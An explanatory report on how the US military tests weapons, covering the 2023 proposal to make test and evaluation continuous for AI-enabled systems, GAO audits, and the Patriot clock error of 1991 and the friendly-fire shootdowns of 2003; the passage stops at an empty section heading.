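# Test and evaluation of military AI as a continuum across the life of a system

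## How weapons are tested before fielding, and why AI strains the method

Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering data on how a military system performs (the test) and judging what those data mean for a decision (the evaluation). The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has traditionally put a weapon through a series of set tests before giving it to troops. The most important one comes just before full production. After that test, the armed forces have tended to treat the question of whether the weapon works as largely settled.

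Systems that contain artificial intelligence fit this sequence badly, because both the software and the conditions it works in tend to change after troops have it. Suppose, for example, that the Army wants a reconnaissance drone with a target-recognition model, software that picks out military vehicles in the drone's video and labels them by type for a human operator. Suppose also that the purchase is large enough to count as a major defense acquisition program. The U.S. Code's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* generally sets that threshold at an expected cost of more than $1 billion for research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. A cheap drone would normally fall outside the definition. So would a program on one of the Pentagon's rapid or software-only routes, and the strictest testing rules would not apply to it.

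### From the contractor to the production line

The contractor, the company that builds the drone, runs the first tests. Its engineers check that the parts do what the contract specifies. The airframe must stay up for the required number of hours, and the model must correctly label images that the engineers kept out of its training. The company decides what to redesign, and the program manager, the official responsible for developing, buying and sustaining the system, follows the results.

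Developmental testing checks whether the whole design meets its specification. Contractors and government testers share this work, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Government testers might park known vehicles on a range and fly the drone over them at the heights and light levels in the specification. The program manager decides what to fix, and the Army then holds a review to certify that the drone is ready for operational testing.

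The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". Effectiveness means that these users can accomplish their mission with the weapon. Suitability covers the practical demands of keeping and using it, such as reliability, maintenance, transport and safety. Each service has an operational test agency, separate from the developers, that runs these tests. The agency may test prototypes early, but for a major program such an early assessment cannot replace the initial operational test.

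Congress made that initial test compulsory. Under *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until the test is complete. Testing cannot start until the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon official who independently oversees operational testing, approves the plan in writing. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also fill in war. An assessment based entirely on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count. The Pentagon's instruction on such tests, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also requires that the test articles represent what the factory will produce and that the test run from end to end, with every other system the weapon depends on. So a regular Army unit would fly the drone against a mock enemy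 that hides its vehicles and jams radio links, and pass what it found to the artillery.

DOT&E then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense and the defense committees of Congress receive the same report, and the Pentagon may not make its final decision on full-rate production until they have it. Acquisition officials make that decision. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) describes a procedure in which a board weighed the test reports alongside cost and threat, and an under secretary gave the approval.

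However, Congress requires only a completed test and a report, so a drone with a poor report can still go into production. The Pentagon can also send a drone to troops before the production decision, in which case DOT&E must report as soon as practicable.

### Why Congress wanted a separate testing office

Before 1983 each service generally planned, ran and graded its own operational tests. A 1971 law required the Pentagon to report results to Congress, and the services set up test agencies outside their development commands, but a conflict of interest remained higher up. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that the Pentagon's director of testing answered to the under secretary responsible for developing the weapons.

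In June 1983, Conahan (1983) testified to senators for GAO, in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, that decision-makers were under enormous pressure to go ahead with production whatever the tests showed. The Air Force had approved new electronics for the B-52 bomber in July 1979 but did not begin operational testing until June 1980. It then lacked most of the equipment it needed to imitate Soviet defenses, and the test manager told GAO he could not satisfy himself that the system would counter the threat. The Air Force deployed the electronics anyway. The Navy's own testers recommended against approving the F/A-18 for service in the attack role, partly because of its short range, but the Navy recommended full production. Army testers had found that electronic noise could disrupt the Sergeant York, an antiaircraft gun, but the Pentagon left this out of its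 summary for Congress.

The National Research Council traced this to incentives, and it could happen without anyone being dishonest. A program manager earns promotion by getting a program to its next milestone, and tends to see a defect as something to fix later.

Congress responded by creating DOT&E, which the Pentagon set up in November 1983. The President appoints its civilian director with the Senate's consent. The director can report directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, and cannot be responsible for developmental testing. When legislators considered abolishing the office in 1995, Senator Pryor, who had helped write the 1983 law, warned in a Senate speech, *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), of a return to "students grading their own exams". The office survived, but its staff has been smaller since the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts in May 2025.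 GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviews those cuts.

GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) looked at 13 weapon programs and concluded that DOT&E, an independent overseer, had made testing more realistic and more thorough. For example, DOT&E required soldiers to carry Javelin antitank missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. The Army also made more than 50 design changes after the initial operational test in 1993 and considered technical tests of the changed missile sufficient. DOT&E insisted on another operational test before full production because it believed that results from one version might not hold for the next. Service officials often thought such extra testing was unnecessary, or unrealistic given their budgets. GAO also acknowledged that DOT&E could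 not ensure that only proven systems reached production.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what testers know about a system like the drone comes from designed test events, simulation or operational data.

In a designed test event, the testers choose the conditions, the number of trials and the measures in advance to answer a stated question. They also know the ground truth (what was really there) because they placed the vehicles themselves. These trials are expensive, so testers can run only a small number. Suppose a model labels 60 vehicles in 60 independent trials and gets every one right. A model that errs one time in twenty would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.95 to the 60th power is roughly 0.046), so the test cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 5 percent with much confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without an error. Both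 limits apply only to the mix of vehicles, terrain and weather from which the testers drew their trials.

A computer can simulate thousands of flights overnight, including ones too dangerous or expensive to fly, but the results are only as good as the simulation's match to the real world. Rendered images of a tank, for example, may lack the dust and camera noise that cause a model to make errors in the field. The Department of Defense therefore requires evaluators to check a simulation, state how uncertain its results are, and accept it only for a specific use and range of conditions. Live test results are supposed to be used to correct the simulation. On the F-22 fighter, for instance, DOT&E insisted that data from real flights back up the mission simulator.

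Operational data are the records that fielded systems produce in training, exercises or combat. They can be plentiful, and they come from the most realistic conditions available. Pentagon rules already require test agencies to use exercises as much as they can and to cover whatever remains in the initial operational test. But nobody chose the conditions to answer a particular question, and the ground truth is often missing. If a drone labels a truck as a missile launcher and the truck drives away, the operator may never learn what it was. Misses are even harder to detect, because a log of the model's alerts contains no entry for a tank it overlooked.

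### What a trained model changes

Programmers write the rules of conventional software by hand, for example that a drone turns for home when its battery falls below 20 percent. If the drone fails to turn, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code and correct it. To build a model that recognizes tanks, engineers collect thousands of labeled images instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Engineers cannot read those numbers as rules, so testers find out how the model behaves mostly by trying it. Good results on images like those in the training set are weak evidence of how it will perform on different ones.

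Correcting a trained model usually means adding examples and training it again. This can change numbers throughout the model, so a version that has learned a new type of truck may do worse on a tank that the old version recognized. Updates to hand-written software can also have unexpected effects, so the difference is partly one of degree, but it is large enough that testers still lack good answers about how much testing is enough. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019), a review for DOT&E of 25 years of work on that question, rated progress on the use of statistics in testing "substantial" and progress on AI and autonomous systems "minimal".

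Retraining is only one way a fielded system can come to differ from the one that passed its tests. The model, its surroundings, the enemy and the users can all change.

- The model: engineers retrain it to recognize a new enemy vehicle, and it starts to mislabel friendly trucks.
- The surroundings: a unit takes a drone that did well in the desert to a forest under snow.
- The enemy: tank crews learn to hang netting over their vehicles and put out inflatable decoys.
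- The users: after months of correct labels, operators stop checking them against the video. The model makes no more errors than before, but more of them get through.

Drift is a change in the data a model receives, or in what those data mean, that can degrade the model's performance even though nobody has altered the model. Snow changes the data because the images no longer look like the training images. The meaning changes if the enemy starts hiding rockets under the covers of ordinary pickup trucks. A pickup then looks the same in an image as it did before, but "civilian" may no longer be the right label. In statistical notation, with x for the image and y for the correct label, snow changes P(x), how often each kind of image appears, while the hidden rockets change P(y|x), the probability of a label given the image. The second change is harder to detect because nothing in the video looks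 unusual.

The Department of Defense already provides for follow-on operational tests when a system has been modified, its performance has visibly dropped, or it faces a new environment, mission or threat. It also calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems. A change in operators' habits is not one of the listed conditions unless it shows up as a drop in performance. A follow-on test is also still a separate event that somebody has to see the need for, plan and pay for.

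In a 2023 article, US defense officials proposed T&E as a continuum, in which testing and evaluation would instead run without a break from first concept through use in service. The drone's image tests, range flights, initial operational test and later exercises would all add to one body of evidence, and evaluators would revise their judgment of the drone as its model and circumstances changed. GAO found that leading companies already develop products in repeated cycles of testing and redesign, but that Pentagon policy for major programs largely did not reflect the practice. The proposal raises the question of what standard of evidence should apply to a system in service, where much of the data comes from use and the ground truth is incomplete. It also raises the question of who has the authority to act on that evidence by restricting the system, ordering a retrained model or withdrawing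 it from service. Congress has assigned the roles for the period before full production, but they have long been less clear afterward. In 1997 GAO recorded service officials arguing that DOT&E had no independent authority even to require a follow-on test.

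## The 2023 proposal to make testing continuous

*Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023) argued that testers should inform decisions "continually throughout the entire capability life cycle". Christopher Collins headed the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing, and Kenneth Senechal directed a new approach to testing at Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft. The ten-page article calls for change but does not set out detailed procedures.

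### Finding problems too late

The 2023 proposal mainly criticizes the order of testing. Testers check early whether a design meets its requirements, but they generally wait until late in development to check whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system. A flaw that appears only in a realistic mission can therefore stay hidden until just before fielding, when the program usually has no time or money set aside to fix it. Programs then often cut the system's capabilities to deliver it on schedule.

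Systems engineers draw this sequence as a V. They break a mission into requirements, subsystems and parts down the left stroke, then assemble and test the parts up the right stroke, ending with a test of the whole system in its mission. That last test checks decisions made at the top of the left stroke, often years earlier. Collins and Senechal wanted testing to begin on the left stroke, alongside design.

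Pentagon rules already encourage programs to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests and to share the data. Collins and Senechal thought this did not go far enough, because the phases still mostly happen in sequence and the two groups of government testers still write separate plans for judging the results. They also thought the sequence was unsuited to AI because it does not explicitly provide for systems that keep learning after they are fielded.

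### What would change

The article describes three attributes of a continuum. One is mission-focused testing, in which even the earliest engineering tests produce information about the mission. For example, a contractor testing the reconnaissance drone's radio would record the radio's range and how long an artillery unit waits for a target's position when an enemy jams the signal.

A single evaluation framework would replace the separate plans. It would set out the decisions officials will face, the information they will need for each one, and the test, simulation or other activity that will supply that information. Testers and engineers would write the framework before a program formally exists and revise it as results come in.

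Better test design means planning tests as a series in which each builds on the results of the last. Bayesian statistics, a way to update estimates as new data arrive, is one tool for this. Collins and Senechal also wanted tests to measure whether operators trust an AI system to the right degree, because in combat they may have to decide almost instantly whether to rely on it.

They named three enablers that the Pentagon would need to build:

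- Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, people in simulators, and forces that exist only in software. It lets testers try out groups of systems that are too complex, or too secret, to test together in the open.
- A model-based environment is a shared set of computer models and data that designers, mission planners and testers all use. Collins and Senechal considered it the most critical of the three. It applies digital engineering, the use of such models and data as the main record of a system throughout its life.
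- A "digital" workforce would know how to build and question those models.

### Modeling before designing

Collins and Senechal summed up the traditional process as "design-build-test-fix-test" and wanted to replace it with "model-test-validate-design-test". Suppose the drone sends its video to a computer on the ground, which runs the target-recognition model. In the traditional process, engineers design the drone, build it and show that it meets its specification on a range without jamming. Then, in the initial operational test, the mock enemy jams the link and the video arrives in fragments. Engineers can fix this by putting the computer on the drone, but the added weight requires a bigger battery, and the program has to repeat flight tests it has already paid for.

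In the proposed process, engineers first write a computer model of the mission, including the drone, the video link, the jammer and the waiting artillery. They test the idea by running the model thousands of times and find that the jammer usually breaks the link. To validate the model, they fly an existing drone with a similar radio against a real jammer and compare the losses with the prediction. They design the new drone, with its computer on board, only after validating the model, and then they test it.

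The saving depends on the validation step. If the engineers have underestimated the jammer, every simulated run will repeat the mistake. Even a good model of radio jamming cannot show whether the drone will mistake a tank under netting for a truck. Collins and Senechal accepted that live, open-air tests remain necessary, partly to check the models. They also suggested scoring the trustworthiness of a model's results from 0 to 9.

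### Earlier versions of the idea

Much of this was almost twenty years old. At a defense industry conference in 2005, the military analyst Tribble (2005), in *Interweaving Test and Evaluation throughout the Systems Engineering Process*, called for testing to become a "continuum" and for programs to push it "to the left". One of his diagrams even shows T&E as an integral over time:

T&E = ∫ (contractor, developmental, operational and live-fire tests, experiments, simulation, analysis) dt, from program start to system disposal

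This can't be used for actual calculations, but it reflects the same ambition as the 2023 article. Tribble's best examples came from ships that the Navy had not yet built. Operational testers and sailors reviewed the design of the LPD 17, a ship that carries Marines and their landing craft, and found choke points in its passageways and blind spots for its weapons. A similar review of the next aircraft carrier, then called CVN-21 and now the Ford class, found problems with the layout of the flight deck. Such flaws cost far less to correct in a drawing than in a finished ship. Tribble wrote only a short passage about the years of service, mostly about testing upgrades before the fleet receives them.

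Two years later Jacobs, Gaver and colleagues (2007), in *A Continuum of Testing*, compared weapons with new drugs, which can go through laboratory, animal and clinical trials and still turn out to have serious side effects once patients take them. One of the four, Ernest Seglie, worked at DOT&E. The paper also presents a mathematical model of the choice between early and late tests. A weapon has hidden design defects, some of which seldom show up in cheap early tests. Testers run early tests until r1 in a row reveal no defects, then expensive late tests until r2 in a row reveal none, and spend the rest of the budget on weapons for the field. The problem is to choose r1 and r2 to maximize the number of missions in which no defect causes a failure.

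Suppose a defect has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice in any one early test. Its chance of escaping ten in a row is then about 35 percent (0.9 to the 10th power). If more realistic tests lower the chance of escaping each one to 70 percent, the chance of escaping all ten falls to about 3 percent. Jacobs and colleagues found that when early tests get better at exposing defects, it is worth running more of them even though they cost more. The program then needs fewer late tests, and more missions succeed.

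This is a good argument for testing early, but it does not support testing throughout a system's life. In the model, all the defects are present at the start and testing can only remove them. Retraining an AI system or facing a new enemy decoy can introduce new ones. For fielded systems, Jacobs and colleagues offered only general advice to collect lessons and learn from training and exercises.

The digital part of the proposal came from the Department of Defense's *Digital Engineering Strategy* (2018), which called for a shift from "design-build-test" to "model-analyze-build". Until then, engineers had often discarded their models at the end of one phase and built new ones for the next. The strategy proposed keeping a single set of models from concept to disposal, with everyone working from the same current version.

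The proposal's nearest forerunner was Senechal's own Navy program, capabilities-based test and evaluation. Its testers break a mission into tasks, such as flying to an area, tracking a target and producing targeting data, and plan all their tests around them. According to *Testing for the real world*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, testing a device on its own gives cleaner results but can hide conflicts with other equipment that appear only in the fleet. The Naval Air Warfare Center's aircraft division, NAWCAD (2018), had already listed live, virtual and constructive testing among the program's enablers.

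In 2023, Collins and Senechal mostly combined these ideas. They joined the Navy's mission-based testing to the Pentagon's digital models, proposed one evaluation framework for any kind of program, and gave learning systems as a reason to continue testing after a system enters service. Collins also had more influence than an ordinary conference speaker, because his office drafts the Pentagon's policy on developmental testing.

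### Little on testing after fielding

Most of the 2023 article is about testing earlier, despite its title. Collins and Senechal want mission-focused testing to begin "as early as possible" and the evaluation framework to exist before a program formally starts. This would move test work from the right side of the V to the left. They plan to start with new programs rather than systems that troops already have.

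Collins and Senechal discuss systems in service mainly because some of them learn. They write that it will be especially important to validate systems that "learn and continually adapt in the field", and that such systems will need repeated testing throughout their use to remain trustworthy. The second point appears in a list of challenges, where they say that someone still has to develop the methods. They do not work out which data a unit should record, how to establish the ground truth, how far performance may fall before someone must act, or who should act.

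The closest the 2023 proposal comes to continuous testing is the digital twin, a computer model of one particular aircraft or vehicle that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. This could work well for engine wear, which sensors can measure. It is less clear how it would work for a target-recognition model. If an enemy begins to use inflatable tanks, a simulation without them will keep predicting good results until someone notices the change, which is difficult, and adds them.

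### The sequels of 2024 and 2026

Later articles in the same journal filled in parts of the plan. Suzanne Beers of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, worked out the evaluation framework in *Decision-Supporting Capability Evaluation throughout the Capability Development Lifecycle* (2024). Her method, the Decision Support Evaluation Framework, works backward from a decision. Planners write down what someone has to decide, when, and what that person needs to know. They then name the capabilities to evaluate, and finally the events that can supply the data, which may be wargames and exercises as well as tests.

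The row below is an illustration based on her account of how a prototype becomes a formal program.

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | What to evaluate | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the prototype drone become an acquisition program? | Does it work reliably enough, and does it help a unit find targets? | Technical maturity and mission effectiveness | A large regional exercise in which troops use the drone |

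The last column raises a practical problem. Exercises offer realistic conditions, but commanders hold them mainly to train their forces and rehearse their plans, not to collect data on one prototype. Beers suggests writing the data needs into the exercise plan in advance so that collection does not interfere with training. Part of the exercise would then be closer to a designed test event. If the planners also recorded where every vehicle really was, evaluators would have the ground truth that operational data usually lack.

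Planners could fill in a similar row for a drone already in service, with the decision "Should units accept the retrained model?" Beers includes changes to fielded systems among the decisions her framework could serve, but she describes in detail only long-range planning, technology research, prototypes and groups of linked systems. The framework also does not specify how good the evidence must be, so a planner could complete every cell in the row and still not know whether 60 correct labels are enough or 300 are needed.

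A third article, in 2025, described development as a "campaign of learning". *Continuous Integration Test and Evaluation Concept of Operations* (2026) then turned to the engineering. Fisher, Jimenez and colleagues, who wrote it, also work at MITRE, and the Pentagon office that supported them is responsible for developmental testing, Collins's former subject. Their rule is to "integrate and test early, small, and often". They reason that software companies can test continuously because joining and running pieces of code costs almost nothing, which is not true of wings and engines. So engineers should first build models of the whole system that they can connect and run like software, then replace the models with hardware piece by piece. Long gaps between tests are dangerous because every new component can interact with the others in ways that nobody predicted.

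Fisher and colleagues say more than the 2023 article did about the years a system spends in service. They propose feeding data from operators and maintainers into digital twins, which engineers would use to plan repairs and try out upgrades. They borrow a general's slogan, "every jet a test jet". The aircraft would need instruments to record the data, and engineers would have to keep checking the twin against the real aircraft. Fisher and colleagues still do not explain what evidence would justify grounding a jet or withdrawing a software version.

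Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that contractors want to keep their models secret and that security rules make it hard to combine data of different classifications. Incentives are also a problem, because a model is often most useful to the next program that reuses it, while a program manager answers only for the cost and schedule of the current one. As a precedent, they cite the Pentagon's adoption of modular designs with open interfaces. The Pentagon set up a task force for such designs in 1994, and Congress first required the approach for major weapons in a law for fiscal year 2017.

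### Why the office now says "developmental"

The Pentagon office behind the proposal, the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, has since added the word "developmental" to the name. Its undated web page, *developmental Test & Evaluation as a Continuum*, repeats most of the 2023 ideas, including support for learning systems after fielding, but gives no reason for the change.

The most likely explanation is legal authority. GAO notes in its 2025 audit that Congress has divided responsibility for testing policy between the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who sets it for developmental testing, and DOT&E, which sets it for operational testing. Collins's office belongs to the Under Secretary, so it can promote a continuum of developmental testing by itself but would need DOT&E's agreement for a continuum of all testing. The office has also broadened the meaning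 of "developmental". Its definition now includes testing alongside operational tests and "throughout operations and sustainment".

The division matters because a continuum brings testers closer to developers, and Congress wanted to keep the two apart. In 2005, Tribble openly called for testers to become "more committed to program success" and for operational testers in particular to move from oversight toward early insight. Early involvement can save a program from an expensive mistake, but a tester who has spent five years helping to shape a design may find it harder to report that it does not work. The initial operational test remains a separate check on major programs, but the law provides no equivalent safeguard for judgments that developmental testers make years after a system is fielded.

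### Does it save time?

Advocates of the continuum promise faster delivery and earlier discovery of problems, but the evidence that continuous testing would shorten delivery times is weak. Delivery does need to be faster. In June 2025 GAO found that major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for the programs it had reviewed in 2019.

The clearest figure comes from Senechal, who said in Aviation Today's *Navy Finally Embracing Mission Based Platform Testing* (2018) that mission-based testing had put one project six months ahead of schedule. The project is unnamed, Senechal was the official in charge of the method, and the planned schedule may have been generous. Collins and Senechal wrote that programs were already using "model-test-validate-design-test", and cited a single 2021 trade-publication article as an example.

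The case for finding flaws early is somewhat stronger. Tribble's ship reviews found specific flaws before construction, though he did not estimate what they saved. Jacobs and colleagues described an inflatable boat for Navy special forces. Combat users helped test competing prototypes before the Navy signed a production contract, and the boat met or exceeded all its operational requirements. It was also much more reliable in early use than the craft it replaced. But its design was newer too, so the testing may not fully explain the improvement, and a small boat is much simpler than a fighter aircraft or an AI system.

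Digital models helped shipbuilders use space on the Ford-class carrier, but its testing still followed much of the old pattern. The 2018 strategy presented the Ford as the first ship designed entirely with a full-scale three-dimensional model, and projected savings of $4 billion over its 50-year life. In 2025, GAO cited the program as one that had not fully adopted iterative testing, in which each round of results feeds the next round of design.

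Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody can establish a causal link between leading digital practices and how major programs turn out. They rely instead on what successful companies do, including the defense firm Anduril, and their source for Anduril's methods is an article on the company's own website. GAO's case for iterative testing also rests on successful companies. When the Pentagon asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations, GAO replied that weighing the costs was the Pentagon's job.

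There is also reason to doubt that late testing is what slows programs. GAO has found that many programs begin with unrealistic plans and that tests only reveal the problems. Earlier tests would reveal them sooner, but this helps only if officials are willing to change the plan.

### GAO's audit of December 2025

From August 2023 to December 2025, GAO audited how far the Pentagon had modernized its testing. The auditors compared the testing policies of the Pentagon and the military services with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing iteratively, using digital twins and shared data, and asking users for feedback throughout. They also visited three test organizations and read the acquisition strategies and test plans of eight programs.

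The programs were the Air Force's T-7A trainer, F-35 and new sensors for the F-22; the Army's augmented-reality goggles, XM30 infantry vehicle and long-range assault aircraft; and the Navy's Ford-class carriers and a landing craft. Eight programs cannot represent the whole Pentagon, but the auditors chose these partly because officials or documents had identified them as possible users of modern tools or testing methods, so they should have been more advanced than most. GAO found no evidence that they had put the companies' practices into operation. None of the strategies and plans covered using digital twins in testing to support iterative development.

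Part of the reason is that testers arrive too late to ask for the models. Officials from nearly half the programs said they had not sought testers' advice when they wrote the acquisition strategy, which shapes what the government will buy from the contractor. Air Force testers said that negotiating for the data and models afterward had sometimes taken an extra year. So the enabler that Collins and Senechal considered most critical can depend on what a program office puts into a contract before any tester joins.

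GAO found that the continuum was not in policy and that the Pentagon as a whole had not adopted it in practice. Officials told the auditors that they were still developing its tenets, preparing a strategy to explain it to other testers, and looking for programs to try it. GAO did not measure how far the Pentagon had carried out this or any other modernization plan, because the plans differed too much in detail. The office had drafted a policy under which developmental testing would cover a system's entire life, but the policy was not yet in force when GAO reviewed it.

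The Defense Science Board (2024), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent scientific advice, also recommended continuous development and testing. A DOT&E official told GAO that testers already knew about the issues the board had raised.

GAO made 13 recommendations, four to the Secretary of Defense and three each to the secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy. The recommendations would require programs to take testers' advice on acquisition strategies, plan iterative tests using digital twins, and sign agreements with users on how to collect their feedback. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Some of the partial acceptances depend on one another. The Pentagon's testing offices said they could not require programs to involve testers early until the acquisition office changed its own rules, and the Navy preferred to wait for the Pentagon.

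The Navy also rejected the recommendation on user agreements, because it already has a policy that programs work with fleet operators when they choose mission tasks and measures. GAO replied that this was not the same as a process for hearing from users throughout testing. On iterative testing, the Navy pointed to capabilities-based test and evaluation, the program that Senechal had directed. GAO answered that the Navy had missed the recommendation's main point, and that digital tools achieve little if testers still follow the same steps in the same order. Testing can therefore focus on missions for years without becoming continuous.

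None of the 13 recommendations deals with evidence from systems already in service. GAO took its standards from the way companies develop new products, so it too was mainly asking the Pentagon to test earlier and more often before delivery. In November 2025, shortly before the audit came out, the Secretary of Defense ordered a broad overhaul of weapons buying. GAO took account of the order in a later review and found that the Pentagon had still not fully adopted iterative development, because its policies did not make that approach a founding principle for every weapon program.

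## Patriot in 1991 and 2003: what combat use revealed

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, shows how hard it can be to use evidence from combat to make a weapon safer. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its software classifies whatever the radar detects, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers wrote its rules by hand rather than training a model, but its crews depend on its classifications much as a drone operator depends on a target-recognition model. The Army has had Patriot since the early 1980s, and combat in 1991 and 2003 exposed faults that led to deaths on its own side.

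Experience in the field can prevent such deaths only if people record what the system did, notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, fix it, and deliver the fix to the units that need it. The fix may be new software, a warning, or a change in procedure.

### The clock error

The fault in 1991 was an arithmetic error. When Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and processes only the signals from the range gate, a small region around that point. If an object appears inside the gate, the software treats it as a confirmed missile. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection.

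The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second from the moment the crew started it, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends (0.000110011001100...), as one third is in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. The error therefore grew with running time:

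error in seconds = clock count × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives the resulting errors and how far each one moved the range gate away from a Scud, the ballistic missile Iraq was firing.

| Running time | Clock count | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 meters |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 meters |
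| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 meters |

After 8 hours, the shift was 20 percent of the gate. Army officials told GAO that Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, after about 20 hours. These figures imply a gate about 275 meters wide, so after 100 hours the radar was searching two and a half gate widths from the missile. GAO's distances assume a speed of about 2,000 meters per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour it gives elsewhere for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would still be more than half a kilometer.

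The clock error alone should not have disrupted tracking, which depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which is far too little to matter. According to Skeel, when the Army modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, it added a more accurate routine for converting the clock count. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole accumulated error remained in the result. GAO does not mention this, and Skeel does not identify his source. If he is right, the clock error became dangerous because an improvement to a system already in service was incomplete.

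### Fifteen days in February 1991

GAO's dates show how close the fix came to arriving in time:

- February 11: the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift after eight hours of continuous running.
- February 16: the office released corrected software.
- February 21: it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them that new software was on its way.
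- February 25: a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for more than 100 hours and never engaged the missile.
- February 26: the corrected software reached Dhahran.

Patriot had no built-in recorder, so the office had the data only because Israeli commanders used portable ones. US commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to connect them, because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down.

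The project office then confirmed the loss of accuracy and changed the software within five days, but it did not work out how long a battery could safely run. The calculation was simple, since a gate that shifts by 20 percent in 8 hours shifts by 50 percent in 20. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Their warning therefore did not give a number of hours, and a crew at Dhahran could not tell from it that they were in danger. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A message on February 11 telling crews to restart every few hours would have removed the problem while they waited for the software, which took ten days to arrive because of wartime transport.

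With a correct clock, the battery could have engaged the Scud, but its interceptors might still have missed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long dispute between the Army and two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over how well Patriot performed against Scuds.

### Why testing had not found the fault

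Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move every few hours so that the enemy could not find it. A test that followed this plan would have ended before the clock error had grown large. The error would also have had less effect in such a test, because the shift it causes is proportional to the target's speed, and the aircraft in the original design flew at up to about 40 percent of the speed of a Scud. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in fixed positions for long periods and faced missiles that Patriot had never been used against.

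It would have been easy to leave one battery switched on for 100 hours and compare its clock with an accurate one. The only endurance test GAO mentions took place after the war. But if Skeel's account is correct, even a thorough endurance test of the original version might have shown no loss of tracking, because the software did not yet use two different ways of converting time. Testers would have had to repeat the test after the wartime modifications. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, often to use what it had just learned about Scuds, and these quick updates introduced new ways for Patriot to fail even as they made it more useful.

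### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot did well against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), which looked for confirmation from other sensors, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

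The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait late on March 22, Greenwich time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together. Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were broad enough for the Tornado's flight path to meet them.

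The battery then checked the aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. The Tornado did not reply. Its encrypted system, Mode 4, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. It also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the ministry. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), so following them more strictly would not have saved the aircraft.

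Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes how this contributed to the next accident. On April 2 a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor destroyed a Navy F/A-18. According to the research organization CNA (2018), an early-warning aircraft had already reported the F/A-18 and its companion as friendly, but Patriot had not matched those reports to its own radar tracks.

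### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

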